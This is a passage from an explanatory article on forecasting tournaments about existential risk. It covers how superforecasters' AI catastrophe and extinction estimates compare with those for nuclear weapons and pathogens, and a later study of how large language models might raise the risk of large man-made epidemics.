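The underestimate of AI progress matters more for the ranking. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The superforecasters who answered a later survey had given a median forecast of 0.225% in the tournament for extinction from AI by 2100. When the institute asked them in the survey to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, their median for human extinction rose to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

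If the superforecasters' estimate for an AI catastrophe rose in the same proportion, it would go from 2.13% to more than 9%, well above their 4% for nuclear weapons. AI would then rank first for both catastrophe and extinction, and the tournament's best-known reversal would disappear. Even a doubling would make the AI estimate roughly equal to the nuclear one. The other reversals, among pathogens and natural hazards, do not depend on the speed of AI progress in the same way.

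### Later forecasts

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither group substantially changed the other's views in four months of argument, even though participants had a financial incentive to be persuasive.

A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, examined how AI might affect the risk of much smaller biological disasters. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of ability, such as matching expert teams on a virology problem-solving test.

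An epidemic of that size would kill about one person in 82,000. The risk of extinction from these epidemics would also rise fivefold only if the same share of them killed everyone. That share could fall if AI mostly helped unskilled attackers cause smaller outbreaks, or rise if it helped a few skilled ones make something far worse. Levin's 2026 estimate for AI comes closer to separating extinction from smaller death tolls, but its top category also includes the zoo scenario.
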